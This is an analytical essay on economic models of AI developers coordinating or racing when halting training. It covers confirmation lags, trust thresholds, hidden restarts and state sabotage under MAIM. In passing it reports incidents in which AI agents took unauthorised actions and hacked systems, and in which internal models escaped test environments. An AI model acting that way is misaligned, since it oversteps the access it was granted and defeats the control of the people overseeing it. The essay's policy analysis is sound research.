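A firm whose rival takes 90 days to notice still does more than six times as well by stopping first as by racing.

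### How slow the news can be

Stopping first and racing are equally good when V_S = V_R. Cross-multiplying gives

(1 + ω/r)(r + λ − α + β) = r + λ + β + ω.

The terms without ω leave α on the right-hand side, and the terms with ω simplify to ω(λ − α + β)/r on the left. The critical news rate is therefore

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = (0.1 × 0.5)/0.75 = 1/15.

(Fudenberg and Koh also state the condition r > α − β, which their own numbers don't satisfy. The formula doesn't need it.)

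With rates measured per year, the critical mean lag is 15 years. If the mean lag is longer than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm does better by racing if it expects its rival to race until the rival hears of a stop. Both firms stopping on the first day is also an equilibrium, because a firm that is sure its rival has stopped would rather stop than race alone, and so needs no confirmation. If the mean lag is shorter than 15 years, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping.

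A firm could break even by stopping, despite a 94 per cent chance of disaster before its rival notices, because racing is worth so little. At these rates a racing firm can expect a disaster after a year on average, so it gains from giving up that year for even a small chance of permanent safe profits.

Fifteen years is also a result of the numbers Fudenberg and Koh chose and of the way they model the lag. Because the news can arrive on any day, a 15-year mean lag still leaves a 6 per cent chance that the rival notices within the first year. Real evidence often has a minimum delay. If the rival instead notices after exactly d years, the stop value becomes

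(1 − e^(−(r+λ+β)d))/(r + λ + β) + e^(−(r+λ+β)d)/r,

and it falls to the race value at d = 2.3 years. The table gives both critical lags for several changes to the example.

| Change | Critical lag if the delay is random (mean) | Critical lag if the delay is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 2.3 years |
| Hazard only just above α (λ = 0.51) | 5.2 years | 2 years |
| Very impatient firms (r = 1) | 1.5 years | 8 months |
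| Lower hazard and impatient firms | 6 months | 4 months |
| Lower hazard and weak rivalry (β = 0.01) | 5 months | 4 months |
| All three changes | 15 days | 14 days |

A discount rate of 1 might describe a firm that expects to run out of money within a year or so. When rivalry is weak, a rival's progress barely hurts a firm, so racing side by side is fairly tolerable. With λ = 0.51 and β = 0.01, racing is worth 8.3 years of profit and a safe joint stop is worth 10, so the firm has little to gain by stopping and won't wait long for its rival to follow. Stronger competition makes stopping first more attractive in this model because it makes a permanent race worse.

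Most of these critical lags are much longer than the weeks or months that evidence of a training halt would usually take to arrive. In this model, slow confirmation alone would rarely keep an otherwise willing firm from stopping first. Only the last row has a critical lag shorter than the 19 to 28 days that the public waited for details of OpenAI's summer pause.

The model has no natural unit of time, so these lags are only as reliable as the yearly rates used to calculate them. If the original four rates applied per month, the critical mean lag would be 15 months. But firms would then have to expect a disaster within a month on average, which is hard to reconcile with their having been willing to come this far.

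Even in the yearly version, with α = 0.5, a firm wants to stop only if it believes that further development has at least a 39 per cent chance of ending in disaster within a year. A firm that puts the chance at 5 per cent would carry on after its rival stopped, however quickly and reliably it could verify the stop. Few AI executives have described the danger as starkly as the model requires.

### Why each firm would rather stop second

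Both firms may want the race to end and still prefer that the other stop first. In the earlier example, Birch halted 60 days after Alder. At the model's rates, Birch's profit would rise by almost 9 per cent in that time and Alder's would fall by 4 per cent. Since stops are permanent in the model, Birch would earn about 13 per cent more than Alder from then on. There would also be a 15 per cent chance of a disaster during those 60 days that ruined both firms.

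Each firm therefore has a reason to hold out past τ^R, in the hope of hearing that its rival has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. It is shorter when news arrives fast, because the firm that stops second has less time to pull ahead. When ω is large, stopping second is worth about (α + β)/(rω), while racing together past the threshold costs each firm about (λ − α + β)/r per unit of time. With the numbers used here and a mean lag of ten days, the advantage of stopping second is worth about 0.2 years of profit. Holding out for much longer than the lag makes little sense, because each firm would lose the same amount if both raced for ten days.

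Fudenberg and Koh turn this into a general result. If the news is fast enough, the technology passes τ^R by an amount of order 1/ω on average, so making the news ten times faster reduces the excess roughly tenfold. In the exponential example, the average excess can be no greater than

1/ω + e(λ + β)/(β(ω − ω_cap)), where ω_cap = e(λ + β)(r + λ + β)/β ≈ 18.35 a year

and e is about 2.718. The limit applies only if ω is above ω_cap, which means a mean lag of less than about 20 days.

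This guarantee is very loose. It allows an average excess of 15 days for a mean lag of one day, 96 days for a lag of five, and 283 days for a lag of ten. At a hazard of 1 a year, racing for 283 days past the threshold would carry a 54 per cent chance of disaster. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though the firms would probably stop much sooner because joint racing uses up the prize so quickly.

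For mean lags between 20 days and 15 years, the theorem guarantees only that both firms eventually stop, unless a disaster happens first, and it sets no limit on how long that takes. Much of the evidence available about real halts would arrive with a lag in this range. In the invented case of a government watching one data centre, the five stages of delay added up to 30.5 days. Cutting that to below 20 days would do more to limit how long each firm waits for the other than to persuade a firm to stop at all.

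### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, signals are never wrong and every stop is eventually discovered. Real evidence fits neither assumption, but relaxing them changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose the rival may never find out about a stop, perhaps because it has no access to the right data centre, but that if it does find out, the mean lag is 30 days. With the original numbers, stopping first still beats racing if the chance that the rival ever finds out is above about 5 per cent.

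A false report that the rival has stopped also does limited harm. It leads the firm that believes it to stop first by mistake. With a 30-day mean lag, stopping first is worth 9.1 years of profit instead of 10, still far more than racing. A rival that shares the same view of the danger would gain little by faking a stop and racing on, because continuing alone forever would be worth 1.7 years of current profit to it, while stopping would be worth 10. At most, it could fake a stop to gain a small lead, then stop for real.

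That reassurance disappears if the firms disagree about the danger. A rival that thinks the hazard is low would keep going after the other firm stopped, so it would have a strong incentive to fake a halt. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard exactly. Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues in his November essay that the risk depends on how carefully developers build the technology. If he is right, a developer could use a halt to lower λ before resuming, a benefit that Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out. Two developers with different safety methods could also reasonably estimate different hazards for the same plan.

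Danger might also persist after both firms stop. AI developers normally keep running their existing models during a halt, and OpenAI's July incident involved agents that already existed. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the hazard stays at the highest level the technology has reached. A firm then stops only if its percentage gain from further progress is at most λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows. If the hazard is high but no longer growing, this expression is zero and neither firm stops, because stopping doesn't remove any danger. A higher hazard also makes racing more attractive in this version, since the firms have less future profit to protect.

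The two firms are identical, but real rivals are rarely level. Suppose Alder is three months ahead when it stops. If the hazard depends only on the most advanced technology anyone has built, Birch can advance for three months without adding to the danger, because it is only repeating what Alder has already done. Birch has no reason to stop before it catches up, even if it hears of Alder's halt the same day. A leader can therefore tolerate slow confirmation, but it has to expect to lose its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states choosing when to use a risky technology, also treats a leader and a laggard separately. In that model, if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up.

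More competitors would probably make stopping first less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for instant observation extends to any number of firms, but they analyse lags for only two. If three rivals each noticed independently after an average of 30 days, the last would notice after an average of 55 days, and the hazard would continue until then. A rival that noticed early might also decide to wait for the others.

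Finally, the model assumes that firms can't restart after they stop. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the backward argument for τ^R fails if firms can restart, and every halt that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 was temporary.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

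Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

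Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition in a post published with the policy. It wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold meant to trigger stricter protections. Governments had also acted slowly, and the company thought it might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes a standard of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

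*Racing to Ruin* implies that Anthropic's argument about competitors is correct if they would never respond to a halt. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74 years of profit, compared with 1.18 if it keeps racing. But if the rival would stop on learning of the halt, and took 30 days on average to learn of it, stopping first would be worth 9.1 years of profit. Anthropic's argument therefore depends much more on whether its competitors would follow than on how long they would take to notice.

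The policy also raises a harm that Fudenberg and Koh leave out, because their hazard is the same whichever firm is ahead. Anthropic fears that if it stopped, a less careful developer would lead. Suppose the hazard doubled to 2 a year from the day the careful firm stopped until its rival noticed. With a 30-day mean lag, the stop value would fall only from 9.1 to 8.5. If the rival never stopped, the value would fall from 0.74 to 0.43. The extra danger hardly affects the decision if the rival would follow within weeks, but it makes stopping alone look considerably worse if the rival would never follow.

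Lifland draws the opposite practical conclusion from Anthropic's. In response to Amodei's November essay, he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. His case for stopping first relies on being able to restart, which would limit the loss if the rival did not respond. But a rival might be less impressed by a halt it knew was conditional.

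In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It soon paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic disclosed the pause around the start of September, about five weeks after the incidents came to light, so a competitor that relied on the announcement would have had little chance to match the pause. On 30 November, the day it disclosed the postponed pretraining run, the company also said it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

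OpenAI had kept the kind of rule that Anthropic gave up. Axios noted that OpenAI's preparedness framework, which dates from 2023, required it to slow Astra's development in August until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI did so without any sign that a competitor would do the same. These episodes show that a developer may stop first because it considers its own model or systems unsafe, whatever it expects from rivals. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop first to start a joint halt.

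A developer can also drop a voluntary promise to stop before having to keep it. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the February change as a broken commitment. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth relying on. A rival that shares this view will give less weight to an announced halt and wait longer for independent evidence.

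The new policy replaced the unconditional promise with commitments that depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Rivals can keep a new model private for three months or more, so Anthropic could be well ahead for that long without the clear evidence that would require it to delay.

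## Waiting for proof when the rival may never stop

Whether a developer should stop alone depends heavily on whether its rivals would follow, and it can rarely be sure that they would. Fudenberg and Koh therefore extend their model to firms that doubt each other. Each firm has probability p of being willing, meaning that it would stop once it learned that its rival had stopped. An unwilling firm never stops. The trust odds ℓ are p/(1 − p), so a 20 per cent chance that the rival is willing gives odds of 0.25.

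The economists call a firm that never stops "crazy", but an AI developer could behave this way for ordinary reasons. It might think the danger is small, or its government might not let it stop.

### Stopping first or on an agreed date

If two firms are willing to end the race, either one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out, or both can stop on an agreed date without waiting for evidence.

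Suppose Alder and Birch agree to stop training on 1 June. On that day, Alder can stop as promised or keep training until it confirms that Birch has stopped. Waiting protects Alder if Birch never stops. If Birch does stop, Alder gains a lead before following, but risks a disaster by continuing. Birch has the same choice, and if each waits to confirm that the other has stopped, neither will ever stop.

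The value of waiting for confirmation, V_W, is what Alder can expect to earn if it waits and Birch has stopped. Until the news arrives, Alder's profit grows at rate α, subject to the same discounting and hazard as before. Alder then stops, and its profit is safe. So

V_W = (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω).

With the earlier rates (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25) and ω = 0.5 (a mean lag of two years), V_W is 0.6/0.11, or about 5.45 years of current profit. The table compares Alder's options in the same unit.

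| What Alder does | If Birch is willing | If Birch never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on the agreed date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Waits past the date for confirmation | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, with no agreed date | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races forever, as Birch does | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If Birch keeps the agreement, waiting costs Alder 4.55 years of profit. If Birch never stops, waiting saves Alder 0.44 years. Alder should therefore keep to the date if the trust odds are at least

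ℓ_low = (V_R − V_S(0))/(1/r − V_W) = 0.436/4.545 ≈ 0.096,

where V_R is the race value and V_S(0) is the value of stopping when the rival never responds. Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9 per cent that Birch is willing.

Stopping first requires more trust here. If Birch is willing, Alder gains 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07 years of profit compared with racing. If Birch never stops, Alder loses the same 0.44 years as before. The threshold is

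ℓ_high = (V_R − V_S(0))/(V_S − V_R) = 0.436/2.067 ≈ 0.211,

or a probability of about 17 per cent.

These two thresholds divide the possible levels of trust into three zones:

- **Low trust, below about 9 per cent.** In every equilibrium, neither firm ever stops, and a disaster eventually happens.
- **Medium trust, from 9 to 17 per cent.** If each willing firm expects the other to stop on the agreed date, both stop. If each expects the other to race, both race. Either outcome is an equilibrium.
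- **High trust, above 17 per cent.** Stopping together is still an equilibrium, and racing forever no longer is. The chance that two willing firms never stop is at most (ℓ_high/ℓ)².

That last limit is loose just above the threshold but tightens quickly as the trust odds rise, from 49 per cent at odds of 0.3 to 4 per cent at even odds.

The thresholds are low because a successful halt is worth much more than the race. Stopping can therefore be worthwhile even when it will probably fail. If each firm has a 17 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that both are willing is only 3 per cent. Otherwise, at least one firm never stops, and a disaster eventually happens.

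### Why faster monitoring can hurt

Fudenberg and Koh find that quicker news of a rival's halt can make a joint halt harder. Suppose the trust odds are 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent. If the news rate is below about 0.43 a year, a mean lag of more than 2.3 years, willing firms can stop together on an agreed date. Above that rate, the agreement fails because each firm would rather wait for confirmation. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news rate passes about 1.79 a year, a mean lag of less than seven months, and every equilibrium between those two rates is a race to disaster.

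Faster confirmation makes it less risky for a firm to keep training until it knows its rival has stopped. A firm that waits years for confirmation exposes itself to years of needless danger if its rival has kept the agreement, while one that waits only weeks can check on its rival at little risk and then stop. Both firms know this, so neither can rely on the other to stop on the agreed date.

Faster news also helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But even with instant news, stopping first requires trust odds of at least 0.049, or a probability of about 5 per cent.

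Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the minimum probability that the rival is willing for each way of stopping to be worthwhile:

| Mean lag | Value of waiting, in years of profit | Trust needed for an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4.1 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 5.5 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 6.9 | 12% | 11% |
| 90 days | 8.9 | 29% | 6% |
| 30 days | 9.6 | 53% | 5% |
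| 7 days | 9.9 | 82% | 5% |

Stopping first and keeping to an agreed date require the same level of trust when the mean lag is about 13 months. With a shorter lag, stopping first requires less trust, and the medium zone disappears.

Evidence of a real halt would usually take weeks or months to arrive. On these numbers, faster monitoring would therefore affect how two developers could stop more than whether they could stop at all. Suppose the evidence takes 30 days to arrive and each firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. An agreed stopping date would fail because both firms would wait. But either firm would gain by stopping first if it expected the other to race until news of the halt arrived.

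Alder needs more trust to stop first if Birch would be slow to notice its halt, and Alder is more tempted to wait if it would notice Birch's halt quickly. A developer can therefore make stopping first safer for itself by becoming more transparent, but its rivals will then be more tempted to wait when an agreed date for stopping arrives.

### What the result depends on

Fast news can do harm largely because a stop is assumed to be permanent. If Alder stops on 1 June and discovers a week later that Birch is still training, it cannot respond. If Alder could restart, Birch would have less to gain by waiting, because fast monitoring would soon expose it and Alder could resume the race. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could support an earlier halt than the firms would otherwise choose, but they leave the analysis to later work.

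Waiting for confirmation would also be pointless unless a firm could learn of its rival's halt while the firm itself was still training.

The analysis of agreed dates is simplest when ω is at least β, which here means a mean lag of four years or less. A firm that waits for proof then does best to keep waiting until the news arrives, however long that takes, because the longer no news comes, the more likely it is that the rival never stops. With slower news, a firm might prefer to overrun the date by a limited time, and the trust needed for an agreed date stays at about 7 per cent.

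The thresholds also depend strongly on how dangerous the technology is. The loss from waiting is proportional to λ − α, the amount by which the hazard exceeds a firm's gain from its own progress. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.6 reduces the chance of a disaster within a year of racing from 63 to 45 per cent. With a 30-day lag, it also raises the trust needed to keep to an agreed date from 53 to 94 per cent, and the trust needed to stop first from 5 to 14 per cent. When the danger only slightly outweighs the gain, two willing firms would find it very hard to keep to a date if they could monitor each other well.

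Finally, the model assumes that both firms begin with the same trust odds and know it. Real developers may trust each other to different degrees, and each may misjudge how much the other trusts it.

### How the proposed halts would work

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and similar models, and would notify the other developers, who would pause their own work on similar models until everyone had adequate precautions in place.

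Alaga and Schuett's scheme is mostly a way of stopping first, but it improves on Fudenberg and Koh's version because the failed test determines which developer stops, so the firms don't have to hold out to see who goes first. The notice also warns the other developers that their own models may be dangerous, which could make some more willing to stop. But Alaga and Schuett don't specify how similar two models must be, so a reluctant developer could say that the warning didn't apply to it.

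Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which deal with mistrust differently. The first relies on public pressure, and the second on an agreement between the developers. In the third, one auditor tests every participant's models, and all the participants pause if any model fails. This version is closer to pausing on an agreed date, because the auditor could signal everyone at once. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses. By default, nobody would monitor or enforce compliance, so the scheme would depend on the developers' goodwill. Alaga and Schuett suggest that notifying developers through a third party could ease some of the antitrust concerns.

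Anthropic proposed something closer to a simultaneous halt in its June 2026 essay. It wrote that for a pause to be meaningful, well-funded labs in more than one country would all have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that its rivals had really done so. It argued that one lab could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because its pause would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation that was needed.

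Anthropic wrote only that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did, which is weaker than that plan. If every developer took this to mean that the others had to stop first, none would ever stop. In the equilibrium where two willing firms race forever, each would stop as soon as it learned that the other had, but that news never comes. A conditional promise can still help by making rivals think the company is more likely to follow them, which gives one of them more reason to stop first.

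Rivals may doubt the promise. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published later that month, describes Anthropic's willingness to take part as vague. It notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before the essay and released two advanced models five days after it. It also predicts that AI will advance by several generations while the parties negotiate. A Chinese developer that shares these doubts would assign low trust odds, and better monitoring can't compensate for odds below 0.049.

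The pacing plan Amodei set out in the autumn called for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has since let in. It also called for democratic governments and industry to control the pace jointly, and for coordination with China. Evaluators who could quickly confirm a halt at Anthropic would make it safer for the company to stop first, but they wouldn't show it what its rivals were doing.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests starting with the US alone. The government could order a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It could later allow some training under stricter rules, with auditors inside the companies to check compliance.

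Within the US, this would be a simultaneous halt that required little trust between the companies, because the law can punish a company for waiting to stop. With the numbers used here, a company that expected penalties of more than 0.44 years of profit for continuing to train would do better to stop, even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't.

The United States would stop before China. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would follow, but says the US could speed up again if it didn't. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If each country took 90 days on average to confirm that the other had stopped, there would be about a 90% chance of both confirmations arriving within a year. That excludes the time either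 government would need to decide. Lifland, who writes for the same group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so a one-sided halt could not last long enough.

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued over whether a single company should stop. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised campaigns for companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supported a global pause, so the practical differences were smaller than they might seem.

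Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a company could stop temporarily, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies. He disputed that getting a company to promise to stop only if others do is simply easier than getting it to stop alone. A company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

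A firm that can restart loses much less by stopping first. With the numbers used here, if the rival never stops, a permanent halt costs the firm 0.44 years of profit, while a 60-day trial halt costs 0.09. But the trial must last long enough for the rival to notice and stop, and for news of that stop to reach the firm. If each of these two steps takes 30 days on average, both are complete within 60 days only 59 per cent of the time. A 120-day trial raises this to 91 per cent and costs 0.16 years of profit. A two-week halt, about as long as OpenAI's in the summer, would have only an 8 per cent chance of being long enough, so it would be a poor way to find out whether a rival would follow.

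### Whether better arrangements would remove the temptation to wait

An agreed date helps two firms in the medium zone choose stopping over racing, but it doesn't reduce the trust they need. Fudenberg and Koh show that willing firms can agree on any common date, but each still has the same reason to wait when the day comes. A later date also prolongs the danger, so a date several months away is worthwhile only if the parties use the time well, for instance to agree on what counts as a halt.

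Staged steps are more promising because they limit what a firm loses if its rival breaks the agreement and can build trust. Suppose Alder starts with trust odds of 0.05. A willing rival would complete the first step 90 per cent of the time, while a rival that never intends to stop would complete it 30 per cent of the time to look cooperative. If Birch completes the step, Alder's odds triple to 0.15. Completing a second step with the same chances would raise them to 0.45, enough for Alder to keep to an agreed date even with a 90-day lag.

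This works only if the steps are hard for an insincere rival to take. A step that sincere and insincere firms would both take provides no evidence about which kind Birch is. Publishing a safety plan is probably too easy, while switching off some training chips under inspection is much more convincing. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments every company trusts could allow gradual de-escalation, though it warns that any company could still defect and restart the race.

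Its main proposals come in a different order, starting with a complete pause because that is the simplest rule to enforce, then moving to rules that allow more research but are harder to run. This order makes sense for a government that can compel its companies to comply, but two rivals that have to earn each other's trust would probably do better to start with small steps.

Monitors installed beforehand would let developers confirm a halt sooner, but this would also make it more tempting to wait for the rival to stop first. They would be most useful if the developers also agreed on who stops first. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which one firm is designated to stop first and the other responds, assuming each sees at once when the other stops. Developers could choose the first firm by lot or let a failed safety test decide, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. With a 30-day lag,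 the designated firm would need to believe there was at least about a 5 per cent chance that its rival was willing to stop too.

An evaluator with access to both developers could also reduce the temptation to keep training while waiting for proof. It would confirm that Alder had stopped before telling it whether Birch had, and do the same for Birch. A firm that kept training would then learn nothing from the evaluator by waiting. With a 30-day lag, the trust needed for an agreed date would fall from 53 per cent to about 7 per cent. If Alder stopped and learned that Birch had not, it could restart after losing only a few weeks. But Alder might still learn about Birch from satellite images, staff gossip or a public announcement by Birch while it kept training.

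## How a hidden restart undermines restraint

If Alder can restart training when Birch fails to stop too, it can also restart secretly after Birch has stopped. Birch then has to worry about the breach lag, the delay before evidence of a restart reaches it. Fudenberg and Koh address this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can resume after a pause.

### Pausing until safety catches up

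The profit rates α and β and the discount rate r mean the same as before. The new element is a safety threshold, the level of AI capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. A racing firm advances at speed one, and the threshold rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at rate λ.

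Models that are ahead of safety stay dangerous during a pause, but only until safety catches up. If the leading firm is a distance D above the threshold, catching up takes time D/g.

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With those values, a constant hazard of 0.8 above the threshold, and time measured in years, two level firms that see each other's moves instantly would gain from a joint pause only if safety could catch up within about 36 days. In a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and remain exposed to disaster in the meantime. Both of OpenAI's completed halts in 2026 were shorter than that.

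If one firm is ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety allows. The weaker firm would therefore not be cheating if an outsider found it training during the leader's pause.

Each firm holds back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. Either firm can restart training, whether to cheat or to punish the other for cheating.

### The lead a firm can build unseen

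Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Until a firm deploys the model, its rival can't see it, and the model creates neither profit nor danger.

Suppose Alder and Birch are level and both advancing at half speed, in step with safety. On 1 March Alder secretly speeds up to full speed, and Birch finds out 90 days later, on 30 May. By then Alder has made 90 days of full-speed progress and Birch only 45. Birch then speeds up too, but neither firm can exceed full speed, so Alder stays 45 days ahead for good. In general, the lasting lead is L(1 − g), where L is the delay before the rival finds out and g is the restrained speed as a fraction of full speed. At these rates, once both firms have deployed the models they built in that time, Alder earns about 45 per cent more than Birch until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

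If the two had agreed to stop instead of advancing at half speed, the same breach would give Alder a lead of the full 90 days.

Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how the extra growth compares with the hazard. Speeding up from g to one raises Alder's profit growth by (1 − g)α while Birch holds back, and by only (1 − g)(α − β) once Birch races too. With a constant hazard, these two numbers separate three cases:

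- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough for restraint. Racing side by side is worth more than pacing, so each firm would speed up even if its rival responded at once.
- If λ is between the two numbers, restraint can hold only up to a critical lag, L*. A firm would gain by racing against a rival that held back, but would lose if the rival soon joined in.
- If λ is at least (1 − g)α, restraint can hold at every lag, because speeding up is too dangerous even if the rival never finds out.

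In the middle case, the threat to race is credible because a firm that has seen its rival break away does best by racing, whatever else the rival may be hiding.

It is also an equilibrium in all three cases for both firms to race, however short the lag. If Birch races anyway, Alder would lose profit by slowing down without making the world safer, because Birch's models would be just as far ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms have been pacing until one considers cheating. Fast detection can therefore protect existing restraint, but it can't get two racing firms to start pacing.

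### How long a lag restraint can survive

In the example, the lower cutoff is 0.5 and the upper one is 1, so a hazard of 0.8 falls in the middle range. Pacing forever is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4 years of current profit.

A firm that starts to race in secret can expect

B(L) = 1/2.3 − (1/2.3 − 1/2.8)e^(−2.3L) ≈ 0.435 − 0.078e^(−2.3L).

The first term is the value of cheating if the rival never responds. The second is the loss from the rival's response, which shrinks as the lag grows. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.357, less than pacing. With a 90-day lag, it is worth 0.391, still slightly less. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of L* ≈ 0.35 years, or about 127 days, and each firm would rather cheat if the lag is longer.

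The critical lag depends strongly on the hazard:

| Hazard a year | Chance of disaster in a year of racing above the threshold | Critical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 39% | No restraint at any lag |
| 0.6 | 45% | 32 days |
| 0.7 | 50% | 72 days |
| 0.8 | 55% | 127 days |
| 0.9 | 59% | 222 days |
| 0.95 | 61% | 318 days |
| 1 or more | 63% or more | No limit |

Faster safety research also helps, because firms give up less growth when they match its pace. With the hazard at 0.8, the critical lag is only 55 days if safety research advances at 0.4 times the firms' top speed. If it advances at 0.6 times that speed or faster, restraint can hold at any lag.

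Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Restraint requires a hazard of at least 0.74 a year with a 90-day lag, but only 0.52 with a one-week lag. The firm has to commit in advance, because a firm that had already decided to cheat would want to keep the evaluator out.

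Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter lag never makes restraint harder here, because a firm that discovers a breach can respond.

The number of days is only illustrative, because it assumes a discount rate of 3 a year, at which a firm values a dollar of profit a year away at five cents. If each unit of time were five years instead, the discount rate would be 0.6 a year, a year of racing would carry about a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and the critical lag would be 21 months. A breach lag of a few months would then seldom matter. But if the yearly chance of disaster were below about 10 per cent, restraint would still be impossible, however short the lag.

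### Undetected breaches and false alarms

In the model, the lag is fixed, every breach eventually comes to light and no alarm is false. Relaxing each of these assumptions in turn changes the critical lag in the 0.8 example:

| Change | Critical lag |
|---|---|
| None | 127 days |
| The lag is random, with the same chance of discovery each day | 196 days on average |
| A false alarm occurs once a year on average, and both firms race ever after | 92 days |
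| The rival can never discover half of all possible breaches | 17 days for the other half |

An unpredictable detection delay deters cheating better than a fixed one with the same average, because a firm that cheats may be caught early. Deterrence suffers far more when some breaches are never detected. If a firm thinks its breach has more than about a 55 per cent chance of never being discovered, even instant detection in the remaining cases won't deter it. The absence of evidence would also be weaker proof that training had stopped, so the rival would have more reason to doubt the halt as the firm's incentive to break it grew.

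False alarms do harm here because the firms respond to them by racing forever. A firm could instead ask for an explanation first or resume training for only a few weeks. These milder responses would reduce the harm from false alarms but would also deter cheating less.

Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms. With more, each firm would have to watch all the others, and a single firm that thought the danger was small could set off a race among the rest.

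The assumption that a model is harmless until its developer deploys it also seems wrong, because in 2026 OpenAI's internal models escaped from their test environments. If hidden models are dangerous too, a developer that cheats takes on that risk before it earns anything from them, which makes cheating less attractive. But the developer can also use a hidden model to speed up its own research, so its lead might keep growing even after its rival starts to race.

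### Sabotage as a response

A firm that discovers its rival has secretly resumed training can resume too, but the rival keeps its lead. A government might try to destroy that lead by sabotaging the rival's project.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states are likely to threaten to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, whether or not anyone plans for it. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. A country that alone controlled such a system might be able to dominate every other, and one that lost control of it would endanger them all. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

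Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM's methods range from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging data centres. They form an escalation ladder, so that a state can begin with mild measures and give its rival a chance to back down.

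MAIM offers a way to enforce a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would be unlikely to accept voluntary halts without a robust way to detect and prevent violations.

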